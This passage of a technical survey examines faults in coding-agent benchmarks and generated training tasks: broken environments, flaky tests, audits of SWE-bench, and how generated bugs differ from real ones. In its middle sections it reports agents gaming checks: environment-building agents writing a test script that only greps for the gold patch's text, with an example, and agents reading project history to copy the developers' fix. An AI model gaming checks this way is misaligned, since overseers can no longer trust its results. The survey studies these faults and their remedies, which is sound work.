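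*InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark built from pull requests to AI infrastructure projects, checks for both faults. A program lists every name that the gold patch introduces and the tests use, and rejects a request that leaves one out. An agent then rejects requests that disclose part of the solution. The request must also present each behavior it covers either as a requirement or as a choice left to the agent solving the task. For `chunk`, the writer would have to either specify what happens to leftover items or leave that choice open, in which case the tests would have to accept both answers.

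## Broken tasks that look like hard tasks

A strict test can fail an agent that has solved the task, and so can a fault in the environment. Either way, the attempt is recorded only as earning no reward, so an agent that fails a task every time gets the same score whether the bug was subtle or the container lacked a library.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the agent

| Fault | What happens | How it appears in the results |
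|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | The container lacks a library or has the wrong version | The tests stop with an import error, and every attempt fails |
| Flaky test | The outcome depends on timing, random numbers or test order | The same patch passes in one run and fails in the next |
| Time limit | The tests or the agent's commands need more time than they get | Long attempts fail, more often on slow machines |
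| Overloaded machine | Many containers compete for memory and processor time | Failures come in clusters and vanish on a quieter machine |
| Network need | A test contacts a website that the container can't reach | Every attempt times out, and so does the gold patch |
| Partly applied patch | The grader applies some of the changes and drops the rest | Tests fail as if the agent had left its repair unfinished |

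Liu and colleagues found several of these faults in the first stage of their audit, which removed 15.3% of the candidates. The container or a command inside it failed in 193 tasks, the tests failed to load or run in 321, and the gold patch did not apply to the code in 126.

They also cut off the network during training and evaluation so that agents could not download the published fix. This made nine SWE-bench Verified tasks impossible, because their tests need network access, for example to send files to a public website or check live links. These tests timed out in every offline run, although agents with network access had solved all nine tasks.

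An environment can also work on one machine and fail on another. Fu and colleagues ran the gold patches of SWE-rebench, a set of about 21,300 mined tasks, on their own machines and dropped the roughly 2,500 tasks that failed.

Generated tasks often share environments. SWE-smith has about 390 tasks for each of its 128 environments, so one missing library could break hundreds of tasks, though adding it could also fix them. Reuse seems to help. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes a training set that reuses environments across tasks from the same repository, and attributes only 2.4% of failed attempts to the environment or the test software. It attributes 75.7% to poor patches, but this category covers any patch that ran and failed a test, so it probably includes some correct patches that strict tests rejected.

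### Why pass rates cannot separate broken from hard

Let q be the share of tasks that are broken, and p the chance that the agent solves a sound task in one attempt. If broken tasks always fail and the attempts are independent, the probability that a task is broken after n failures in n attempts is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose 15% of 1,000 tasks are broken and the agent solves a sound task 30% of the time. If it attempts each task four times, it will fail every attempt on the 150 broken tasks and on about 204 of the 850 sound ones (850 × 0.7⁴). A task it never solves therefore has a 42% chance of being broken. With eight attempts per task, only about 49 sound tasks remain unsolved, and the chance rises to 75%.

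A task maker who wants hard tasks might keep only those that the agent never solved in four attempts. This filter would raise the share of broken tasks from 15% to 42%. With a stronger agent that solves sound tasks 60% of the time, the share would rise to 87%, because the filter would keep 150 broken tasks and only 22 sound ones out of every 1,000.

More attempts help less than the formula suggests, because sound tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance of solving each task in one half of the sound tasks and a 5% chance in the other half. The average is still 30%, but a task that the agent fails eight times now has only a 35% chance of being broken, down from 75%. Pass rates alone don't show how many of the unsolved tasks are sound but hard.

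To filter tasks by difficulty, Fu and colleagues had the language model GLM-4.7 attempt each one four times, and kept successful trajectories only from tasks it solved once or twice. This sampling and filtering cost about $576,000. The filter removes tasks that can never pass, but it also removes the hardest sound tasks and can't reliably exclude flaky ones. If an agent always repairs a trivial bug but the tests crash in half of all runs, the task has a 62.5% chance of getting through the filter, close to the 67.6% chance for a sound task that the agent solves 30% of the time.

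A flaky task does little damage in fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it can penalize correct repairs. Liu and colleagues score each of the eight attempts at a task by its reward minus the group's average. If all eight repairs are correct but the machine terminates one attempt, that attempt scores −0.875 and the others +0.125, so the model learns to avoid what the terminated attempt did.

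Tasks that the model always fails give no such signal, but they use up computing time. During the first 127 updates of a training run on R2E-Gym, 35.0% of the attempts were in groups where all eight failed. Liu and colleagues retired a task after three such groups in a row. If the model solves a sound task 5% of the time, it still has a 29% chance of failing all 24 of those attempts, so this rule probably discards some hard tasks too. Training without the rule made no measurable difference to the score on SWE-bench Verified.

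### What engineers found in the tasks that agents fail

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for behavior that the issue text didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

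The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all the tasks outside the audit are sound, selecting tasks that o3 struggled with raised the share of flawed tasks from 16% to 59%. These faults are in the tests and issue texts, but they affect pass rates in the same way as faults in the environment. One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with a function for finding modular roots. The issue text describes only one of them, and models that fixed it correctly often failed the tests for the other two.

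A task can be broken even if a model solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. In that audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and classified 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter didn't flag.

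The best agent had solved 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, at least one task in ten must be both broken and solved. Loose tests, which make a task look easier than it is, explain some of these cases. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, loose tests were the fault the engineers named most often.

### How much the machine changes the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, under six limits on memory and processor use. Under the strictest limit, the system killed any container that even briefly exceeded its stated allowance, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. That rate fell to 2.1% with three times the allowance and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's score was six points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest.

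Most of that gain came from the extra resources making the tasks easier, not from preventing crashes. Up to three times the allowance, the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large libraries. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, although a solution that needs less memory exists. Whether the environment or the agent is at fault depends on whether the memory limit was meant to be part of the problem.

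Repair tasks seem less sensitive to memory limits. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, Anthropic's score rose by only 1.54 points with five times the memory. For these tasks, faulty tests and issue texts are probably a larger problem than too little memory.

Load matters too, because training runs hundreds of containers at once. Liu and colleagues ran up to 252 on the machine that was also training the model. They reserved a quarter of a processor core for each container and let it use up to four cores, assuming that the containers would not all be busy together. In separate work on strengthening loose tests, they repeated the two-run check on 5,351 tasks that had already passed it, and 136 failed. When they reran a sample of these with fewer containers at a time, about one in five passed. Load explains some of these failures, but the rest of the sample must have another cause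 or need an even lower load.

Environments can also break after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and lists changes in outside dependencies as one way such defects build up. Correcting the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. A benchmark can thus still compare agents when some of its tasks are broken. A stable ranking doesn't protect training, because the model learns from the reward for each attempt.

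### When an environment fault makes a bad task look valid

Environment faults can also make a test fail before the gold patch and pass after it for the wrong reason. Suppose the container lacks an optional library that the old code imports, and the gold patch happens to remove the import. Every test that loads this code then fails before the patch and passes after it, so the task passes the two-run check even if no test checks the reported bug. An agent that fixes the bug but keeps the import gets no reward, while one that only deletes the import gets full reward.

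Flaky tests can make a harmless edit look like a bug. A test that fails at random 5% of the time has a 4.75% chance of failing on the edited code and passing on the original. With ten such tests, the chance that at least one does this is 39%. About half of SWE-smith's candidate bugs broke no test, so a task maker who ran the tests only once on each version could accept many harmless edits as bugs. A language model would then write an issue about a failure the edit had not caused, and an agent that submitted an empty patch would usually pass.

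The risk grows when agents build the environments, because they can satisfy the check without building anything that works. Fu and colleagues' system shows how automated building proceeds:

1. One agent searches the repository for installation and testing instructions.
2. Another writes a Dockerfile, the list of commands that builds the container.
3. A third writes a script that runs the relevant tests, adds new ones where needed, and prints a special marker with the result.
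4. The system uses the script for the two-run check.
5. A fourth agent reads the logs and sends corrections back to the others.

Starting from 572,114 pull requests, the system produced 45,320 environments at a cost of $891,000, or about $20 each.

The agents receive feedback until the two runs come out as required, which gives them a reason to find shortcuts. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes building agents that exploited superficial checks in this way. One example is the kind of script that SWE-Universe's agents wrote, which only looks for the gold patch's text. For the `chunk` function, it could look like this invented version:

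```bash
if grep -q "range(0, len(items), size)" chunk.py; then
    echo "RESULT=0"   # report success
else
    echo "RESULT=1"   # report failure
fi
```

The script passes the check, but an agent that wrote a correct loop in any other way would fail, so the task would look extremely hard. The Qwen team filters out such scripts. It also trained a model specifically to build environments and uses another agent to look for ambiguous tasks and misaligned tests. Fu and colleagues' fourth agent checks both successful and failed runs for results written directly into the script.

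A task's container can also include the answer. Most of the training sets that Liu and colleagues used include each project's later history, which contains the developers' fix. In one training run where they had not removed this history, the share of attempts that looked at it rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The two-run check can't reveal this fault because it doesn't involve an agent. A generated task has the same fault if its container keeps a copy of the code from before the bug was injected.

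### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to run the gold patch many times. If it ever fails, the task or the machine is at fault. But rare failures take many runs to find. Ten runs have only a 40% chance of exposing a test that fails 5% of the time, and reaching a 90% chance takes 45 runs. At one minute per run, running 50,000 tasks 45 times each would take 37,500 machine-hours. The runs should also be done under the same load as training, since a test that passes on a lightly loaded machine may time out on a heavily loaded one.

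Separate error codes take much less work. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing tasks, warns that a missing system library looks like a failed test when one command both sets up the environment and runs the tests. SWE-Hub therefore uses one agent to make the tests runnable and another to run them and report the results in a standard format. Similarly, if Fu and colleagues' marker is missing from the output, the script did not finish, and the result can't be used to judge the patch. But error codes can't identify a flaky test that fails with an ordinary assertion error.

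Once a system can recognize environment failures, it can mask them, which means leaving those attempts out of the training update. But an agent may cause the failure itself, for instance by starting a program that uses all the memory. If the system masks every crash, an agent that would otherwise have failed loses nothing by crashing. Liu and colleagues cite two projects that masked attempts that ran out of time or text. Training collapsed in SWE-Master, while SkyRL-Agent used masking successfully. Liu and colleagues themselves score an attempt that runs out of time as an ordinary failure, which avoids the loophole but penalizes the agent when the machine is slow.

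Generous limits prevent many of these failures. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, after trial runs with ample resources, and its developers report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. A training program that makes millions of attempts could hardly let many of them run that long.

Task makers can also sort tasks before training. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) attaches labels that warn of problems such as external dependencies. Agents solved tasks with a clean label much more often than flagged tasks of similar size in the same languages. This gap could mean that the flagged tasks are broken, or only that they are harder. Reading the failed attempts gives better evidence. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, recommends running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. If the algorithm is meant to be the hard part but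 every attempt fails on something else, the task is hard for the wrong reason. A person has to review the failures for each task, so this method suits a benchmark of a hundred tasks better than a training set of 50,000.

### Proving a task broken before any agent runs

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) can find a contradiction between the issue text and the tests without any attempts at the task. It uses three agents and Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematical proofs. One agent reads the issue text and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small Lean program that computes the intended behavior. A second translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the intended behavior fails a test.

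Suppose an issue requires `chunk` to keep an incomplete last piece, but a test checks that five items give `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`. The Lean program returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`. Lean can prove that any implementation that meets the issue's requirement will fail the test. The proof applies only to the Lean translations, so a mistranslation can produce a false result. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 of these proofs and judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious.

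SpecGuard was tested on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the issue text. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0% of the contradictions and proved 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and reached no conclusion on the rest. When the same model acted as a judge with five votes, it wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, and the judge cost $0.84.

SpecGuard also flagged 6.0% of the unaltered tasks as contradictory, compared with 2.3% for the judge. If 15% of a training set contained such contradictions and these rates held, about 63% of the tasks SpecGuard flagged would really be broken. The true figure could be higher, because SWE-bench has faults of its own, so some of the 6.0% may be correct detections. Discarding the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones would remove about 92% of the contradictions, but also about 24% of the unaltered tasks.

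Natural contradictions are harder to find than planted ones. SpecGuard detected nine of the 22 natural contradictions that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from recent GitHub projects, and proved eight of those nine. It wrongly cleared one and reached no conclusion on the other twelve. The method can't detect a missing library, a flaky test or an overloaded machine, because it compares only what the issue text and the tests require. Finding those faults still requires running the tests, preferably many times and on a busy machine.

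## How generated tasks differ from real issues

A generated task can have sound tests, a clear issue text and a working environment, yet still look little like the work developers bring to a coding agent. Researchers usually check for this by comparing generated tasks with mined ones, which come in the same format. The result often depends on which mined tasks they choose.

### Kinds of defect

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, built a training set from 18,409 mined tasks and 13,710 generated ones. For the generated part they used two of SWE-smith's methods, fixed syntax-tree edits and rewriting a function from its header and docstring. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 sort the tasks into ten kinds of defect:

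| Kind of defect | Mined tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic or condition | 29.9% | 49.4% |
| Interface mismatch (a function no longer accepts or passes on what its callers expect) | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| Input validation and edge cases | 16.1% | 5.9% |
| Missing import or name | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Departure from an outside standard | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Stale or inconsistent stored data | 6.4% | 2.6% |
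| Faulty class setup or inheritance | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Three rarer kinds | 3.0% | 1.1% |

More than a third of the generated tasks would have to change category for the two columns to match. The generation methods explain much of this difference. Swapping the branches of an if-else produces a logic error, and deleting an assignment leaves later lines using an undefined variable. A rewritten function keeps its old header, so it will rarely be incompatible with the code that calls it. Input validation bugs are probably rare because the existing tests seldom include invalid input.

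The percentages are rough because a model assigned the labels and many bugs fit more than one category. All ten categories describe bugs, so the model had to label any mined feature request as a type of bug, which may have inflated the share of interface mismatches.

The categories come from Sonwane and colleagues, who used them to compare accidental bugs with deliberate ones. The accidental bugs, which an agent caused while adding a feature, were spread most evenly across them, in a mix close to that of R2E-Gym and SWE-bench. SWE-smith's bugs were disproportionately logic errors. Most of the deliberate bugs involved corrupted stored data or functions that change data they share with other code. However, the prompt for deliberate bugs had suggested such mistakes, including shared references, global state and hidden changes to nested data, so a different prompt could have produced a different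 imbalance.

An even mix of task types may well be useful for training, but it doesn't make the tasks more like real work. Two categories account for 56.5% of Tao and colleagues' mined tasks. Chen and colleagues present the balanced mix of bugs from SWE-at-Scale as a strength, but they had deliberately balanced its training data.

Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the bugs generated for a single file are. They generated 200 candidate bugs for each of 50 files and calculated the entropy of the bug types, which is higher when there are more types and they occur equally often. SWE-at-Scale reached 2.06 bits, about as varied as four equally common types. SWE-smith's method of asking a model to insert a bug reached 1.22 bits, equivalent to a little over two equally common types. Only 62% of the usable patches from that method were distinct.

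To measure realism, Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers pairs of bugs, one generated and one real, and asked which they would be more likely to meet at work. The engineers chose the generated bug in 61.2% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale+, 55.9% for the plain version and at most 51.8% for SWE-smith's rewriting method. They chose inserted bugs much less often. If they could not tell generated bugs from real ones, they would be expected to choose the generated bug 50% of the time. A result of 61.2% means they found the generated bugs more typical than the real ones, which is odd for a measure of realism. Real bugs can be strange, and a generator that leaves out the strange ones would do well on this test.

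### Size and place of the repair

The averages below show why two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the size of generated repairs:

| Tasks | Origin | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Mined | 1.2 | 14 |
| SWE-bench | Mined | 1.7 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mined | 4 | 107 |
| SWE-Lego, mined part | Mined | 3.7 | 138 |
| SWE-Lego, generated part | Generated | 1.0 | 19 |
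| SWE-at-Scale | Generated | 1 | 19 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their bugs need larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified, while Tao and colleagues conclude that their generated bugs are much smaller than the tasks they mined. Both conclusions are correct for the reference set used. The averages for mined tasks probably overstate the size of a typical repair, though, because a few huge pull requests can raise an average and developers often include unrelated tidying.

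The two kinds of task differ more in how far the repair spreads. In SWE-Lego, a mined repair changes 9.5 separate places in the code on average, and a generated one changes 1.3. When a model inserts a bug or rewrites code for SWE-smith, it changes one function in one file by design. The pull requests that Yang and colleagues undid typically involve two to four functions. The bugs that they combined also spread over several functions, but each part is a separate mistake. In a real change, the parts often depend on each other, as when a new parameter has to pass through three functions.

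Accidental bugs, by contrast, come with patches much longer than those for real issues. The patch that introduces one averages 4,376 tokens (words or pieces of words), 11 times the average patch in SWE-bench Verified. Most of those tokens implement the new feature, and fixing the bug may take a single line. A developer's patch shows roughly how much code a person changed to solve a problem, but the gold patch of a generated task reverses whatever the generator did, so its length may be a poor measure of the work an agent has to do.

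### Similar difficulty, different tasks

Yang and colleagues write that SWE-smith's tasks are about as difficult as SWE-bench's. They trained a model on 1,699 human ratings to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, which count as 1, 5 and 9 points. They report average scores of 5.27 to 5.72 for SWE-smith, depending on the method, and 5.01 for SWE-bench.

Their own detailed results don't support that range:

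| Tasks | Average difficulty | Share of SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | 3.30 | 36% |
| Fixed edits | 3.60 | 31% |
| Undone pull requests | 4.88 | 5% |
| Rewritten functions | 5.27 | 8% |
| Combined bugs | 5.72 | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.96 | |
| SWE-bench | 5.01 | |

The published range covers only rewritten functions and combined bugs, which make up 28% of the dataset. The average for all of SWE-smith, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, is about 4.1, which is well below the figure for SWE-bench and slightly above the figure for SWE-bench Verified.

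The rating model is also imprecise. It agreed with the human label on 75.3% of the test tasks, but about 53% of the human ratings were "medium", so always guessing "medium" would have been right about half the time. It was never off by more than one level. It was trained only on mined tasks and rates a task from the issue text and the gold patch, so the long patches of rewritten functions could make those tasks look harder than they are. Still, Yang and colleagues' teacher agent produced 802 successful trajectories from 1,000 inserted bugs and 507 from 1,000 rewritten functions, so rewritten functions probably are harder.

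Success rates give a second measure of difficulty. Sonwane and colleagues ran three models with the same agent software on several sets of tasks:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified are almost equally hard for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on SWE-smith than on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the two sets require somewhat different skills, since a model's gains should otherwise be similar on both. Deliberate bugs were also harder than accidental ones for GPT-4o but easier for the other two models.

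Chen and colleagues had models insert bugs into the same files that SWE-bench Verified uses. GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer model, solved 94.0% of the real tasks but only 52% to 59% of those with inserted bugs, although Yang and colleagues' rating model scores this kind of bug as the easiest. Some of the gap may not come from the difficulty of the bugs, because GLM-5.3-Flash may have memorized some of the published repairs for SWE-bench Verified, and some generated issue texts may leave out what the tests require.

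Two sets of tasks with the same success rate can contain different kinds of work. For example, an agent might fail half the tasks in a set of subtle logic errors, each confined to one function, and also fail half the tasks in a set of simple changes that each span six files.

### Traces of the generator

A generator artifact is a regularity that comes from the way a task was made and is absent from real issues. An agent that sees it in thousands of tasks could learn to rely on it. Some artifacts follow directly from a method or show up in measurements, while others are only plausible:

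| Artifact | How an agent could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The repair lies in one function | Stop searching after one suspicious function | Measured in SWE-smith and SWE-Lego |
| An existing test already fails | Run the test suite to find the bug | Built into SWE-smith |
| The issue's example comes from a test | Make that one example work | Built into SWE-smith's prompt |
| The project's history holds the correct code | Restore the earlier version | Follows from the method if the history remains |
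| A line uses a name that no longer exists | Run a program that lists undefined names | Partly measured: more missing names in SWE-Lego |
| One function's style differs from its neighbors' | Suspect the function that looks out of place | Suspected |
| A docstring contradicts the code below it | Compare descriptions with code | Suspected |

In SWE-smith tasks, the test suite may be the agent's most useful clue, because a visible failing test can lead it straight to the faulty code. With a real bug, the existing tests usually pass, so the agent has to work from the issue report.

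Preventing agents from looking up the solution can make generated tasks less like real issues. Tao and colleagues noticed that their teacher model sometimes looked up the repair in the project's history. For mined tasks, they deleted only the history after the date of the issue. For generated tasks, they had to delete all of it, because the version before the injected bug is the solution. An agent working on a mined task can therefore look up when and why a developer changed a line, but on a generated task it has only a single snapshot of the code. In a trial on 100 tasks, removing the history lowered the teacher's rate of usable trajectories only from 31% to 30%.

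Generated bugs could differ in style from the code around them. A model might rewrite `chunk` with type annotations and long comments in a file where no other function has either. The agent could then pick out the faulty function before reading the issue. Fixed edits could leave similar marks if the program that turns the syntax tree back into code changes the spacing or drops comments. It is unknown how often either happens or whether agents notice.

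*RTLReviewBench* (2026), an experiment on hardware code, supports the idea that small artificial edits stand out. Twelve language models reviewed chip designs, some with bugs in code written by a language model and others with a single changed operator. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 model-written bugs and 9 of 504 single-operator changes. One likely reason is that the model-written bugs are in code generated to look right. The result favors having a model rewrite code over making fixed edits, but both kinds of bug are artificial, so it doesn't show that either resembles human mistakes.

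Generated issue texts can have artifacts too. Some of Sonwane and colleagues' sample issues read like accounts of a test run. In one, for the web-address library tldextract, the supposed user reports that three examples in the documentation fail while all the regular unit tests pass. Another, for the data-validation library Pydantic, includes a script "to reproduce the issue" that contains only ordinary operations, with a comment that they should work. A third, for the numerical library Autograd, reports that it can't stack arrays with three and four columns, but NumPy, the library Autograd imitates, can't do this either. A real user could write any of these, but a model working only from a failed test seems more likely to.

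Length is a less reliable sign that an issue was generated. In SWE-Lego, generated issues are longer than mined ones, averaging 168 words compared with 135. But in Sonwane and colleagues' data, SWE-smith's generated issues are shorter than the real ones in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 312 tokens compared with 448.

### Earlier research on artificial bugs

Mutation testing plants errors, called mutants, in a program and assumes that tests that catch them also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this assumption on 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. This supports using mutants to compare tests, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to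 repair real faults by practicing on mutants.

Research on bug detectors, models that decide whether a piece of code contains a bug, is closer to training coding agents. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained a detector to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. The training examples were made by inserting such mistakes at random, and the detector was nearly perfect on new examples made the same way.

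When real bugs from GitHub replaced the inserted bugs in the test set, the detector's recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56%, while its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell by only 7%. Real bugs of this kind are rare, however, and adding a realistic amount of correct code to the test set lowered precision to 3%.

The second drop has little bearing on coding agents, because every task states that something needs changing. The first is more relevant because the detector missed most of the real bugs, even though they belonged to the same narrow category as the inserted ones. A match between two columns of defect types would therefore be weak evidence that the bugs inside each category are alike. But the detector was a small model that judged code without running it, so the size of its drop doesn't predict how a modern agent would do.

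He and colleagues reduced the problem by training in two phases. The first used about 147,000 inserted bugs and the same number of correct functions. The second used only 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. Leaving out either phase, or mixing the two, gave worse results, so a few real bugs helped even after training on many artificial ones.

### Mined tasks are also a selection

Mined tasks are an imperfect standard for judging generated ones. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that early benchmarks mostly cover bug repairs in Python libraries, frameworks and developer tools, while recent ones include more languages and kinds of work. Generated sets often draw on the same kinds of software as the early benchmarks. Yang and colleagues took the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and kept only those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Sonwane and colleagues then reused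 the same repositories.

Developers ask agents for much more than repairs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected nearly 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. A language model sorted the developers' messages by purpose:

| Purpose of the message | Share |
|---|---|
| Understand existing code | 18.2% |
| Manage versions with Git | 12.6% |
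| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Find and fix a bug | 12.1% |
| None of the named purposes | 31.5% |

The remaining messages concern restructuring code, writing tests and connecting systems. Because the table counts messages rather than sessions, bug repair could account for more than 12% of sessions. A developer who wants a bug fixed may first ask how the code works and later ask the agent to commit the change to Git. Even so, tasks that end with a patch and a test run leave out a lot of what agents do.

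Real requests also tend to be less detailed and more casual than benchmark issues. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening requests from 718 of these sessions with the issue texts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, using a language model to label both. In 88% of the real requests, the developer only stated the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues contained so little. The style was casual in 87% of the real requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark issues. The difference in length is smaller. Real requests average 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four benchmarks.

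Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real requests and removed the details that users usually omit. They kept the code, gold patch and tests the same. Solve rates for seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with each model losing between 4 and 8 points. The losses were mostly larger for bug repairs than for new features.

The casual wording had little effect. For bug repairs, stating the desired behavior added about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details about the user's system had no measurable benefit. Part of the loss with short requests may come from the tests, which can check details the request leaves out. In practice, the developer could have supplied those details when the agent got them wrong.

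SWE-smith writes issues in the style of SWE-bench Verified, so they read more like formal bug reports than like the requests in these sessions. A task maker could easily reduce this difference by asking the model for a short, casual request that still states what the tests require.

Real requirements also emerge over time. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into tasks. In 87.6% of the tasks, the final requirements depended on something the developer had added, clarified or changed after the first message. About 14% of the tasks drew on more than one session. The public part of the collection has 242 tasks in 14 programming languages. Of the developers' patches for these tasks, 57.9% changed no test file, so SWE-bench's mining rule would have excluded them.

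These sessions are also a selected sample. The developers chose to install a recording tool and publish their conversations, and about 69% of the data in SWE-chat comes from one agent, Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues warn that such early adopters may not represent other users. Lu, Zeng and colleagues also kept only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines outside the tests, which excludes small fixes like most of those in SWE-bench Verified.

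## What agents trained on generated tasks can do elsewhere

An agent that overfits to a task generator would improve much more on new tasks from that generator than on real issues. Suppose an agent trains on SWE-smith tasks, and its success rate rises from 40% to 70% on SWE-smith tasks it has never attempted, but only from 30% to 31% on real issues. Most of what it learned then works only on generated tasks. For example, it may have learned to run the test suite and go straight to the function behind the first failure. The comparison needs new tasks because the agent can also improve on its training tasks by memorizing them.

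Most studies of training sets report only how well the agent does on real issues. They train a model, test it on SWE-bench Verified and compare its score with those of other models. This can show that training on generated tasks helps with real issues, but not how much of what the agent learned helps only on the generated tasks. Two studies of reinforcement learning come closer to measuring this because they also track the agent's success on its training tasks.

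### Which generated bugs teach the most

Yang and colleagues compared four of SWE-smith's methods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks made with each method, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 507 successful trajectories from each set:

| Method | Teacher's successful trajectories | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Undone pull requests | 557 | 9.2% (±1.7) |
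| Rewritten functions | 507 | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Fixed syntax-tree edits | 745 | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Inserted bugs | 802 | 5.7% (±1.5) |

The top three scores are within 0.6 points of each other, or three tasks out of 500. So fixed edits, which a program makes at almost no cost, were about as useful as changes developers had once made, though the two look very different.

Inserted bugs, the largest group in SWE-smith, did 3.5 points worse than undone pull requests. If the margins are standard errors, this gap could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 7.9 points. If the margins are 95% intervals, the gap is probably real. The teacher solves more of the inserted bugs, but the limit of 507 trajectories removed that advantage.

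Inserted bugs are the easiest of the four kinds, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain their poor result. Yang and colleagues also built four training sets of 500 trajectories with average difficulty scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Students trained on them scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no trend. The number of repositories mattered more. With 700 trajectories on fixed edits, the score rose roughly logarithmically as the number of repositories increased from 4 to 100.

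Yang and colleagues then trained models on a single repository. They took a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, made 1,276 fixed edits in it, and trained on 700 trajectories. They tested the models on the 22 SymPy issues in SWE-bench Verified from after the cutoff. The small model solved 21.2% of them, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 trajectories from 100 repositories. The same extra training raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 42.4%.

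There are so few issues that each of these gains amounts to about two more solved. If the effect is real, training on artificial edits taught the models something about SymPy's code that also helped with real bugs. Both models got slightly worse at other repositories.

Sonwane and colleagues expected accidental bugs to teach more than deliberate ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 5,621 trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which gave a score of 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They then continued with about 1,200 more trajectories from one of four sources:

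| Added trajectories | Score, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |
| More from R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| More from SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |

Agents trained on accidental bugs solved only six or seven more tasks out of 500 than agents trained on more of the older data. With a 14-billion-parameter model, adding accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. The larger model scored highest, at 54.6%, when trained on accidental bugs together with all the older trajectories.

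According to the paper's abstract, accidental bugs gave a 2% improvement with half the training data, but the paper describes all four additions in the experiment as the same size. The saving in data is clearer in a comparison with SWE-Mirror, another group's model, which scored 52.2% after training on 12,000 trajectories. Sonwane and colleagues reached 51.9% with about 7,000, but they used different agent software.

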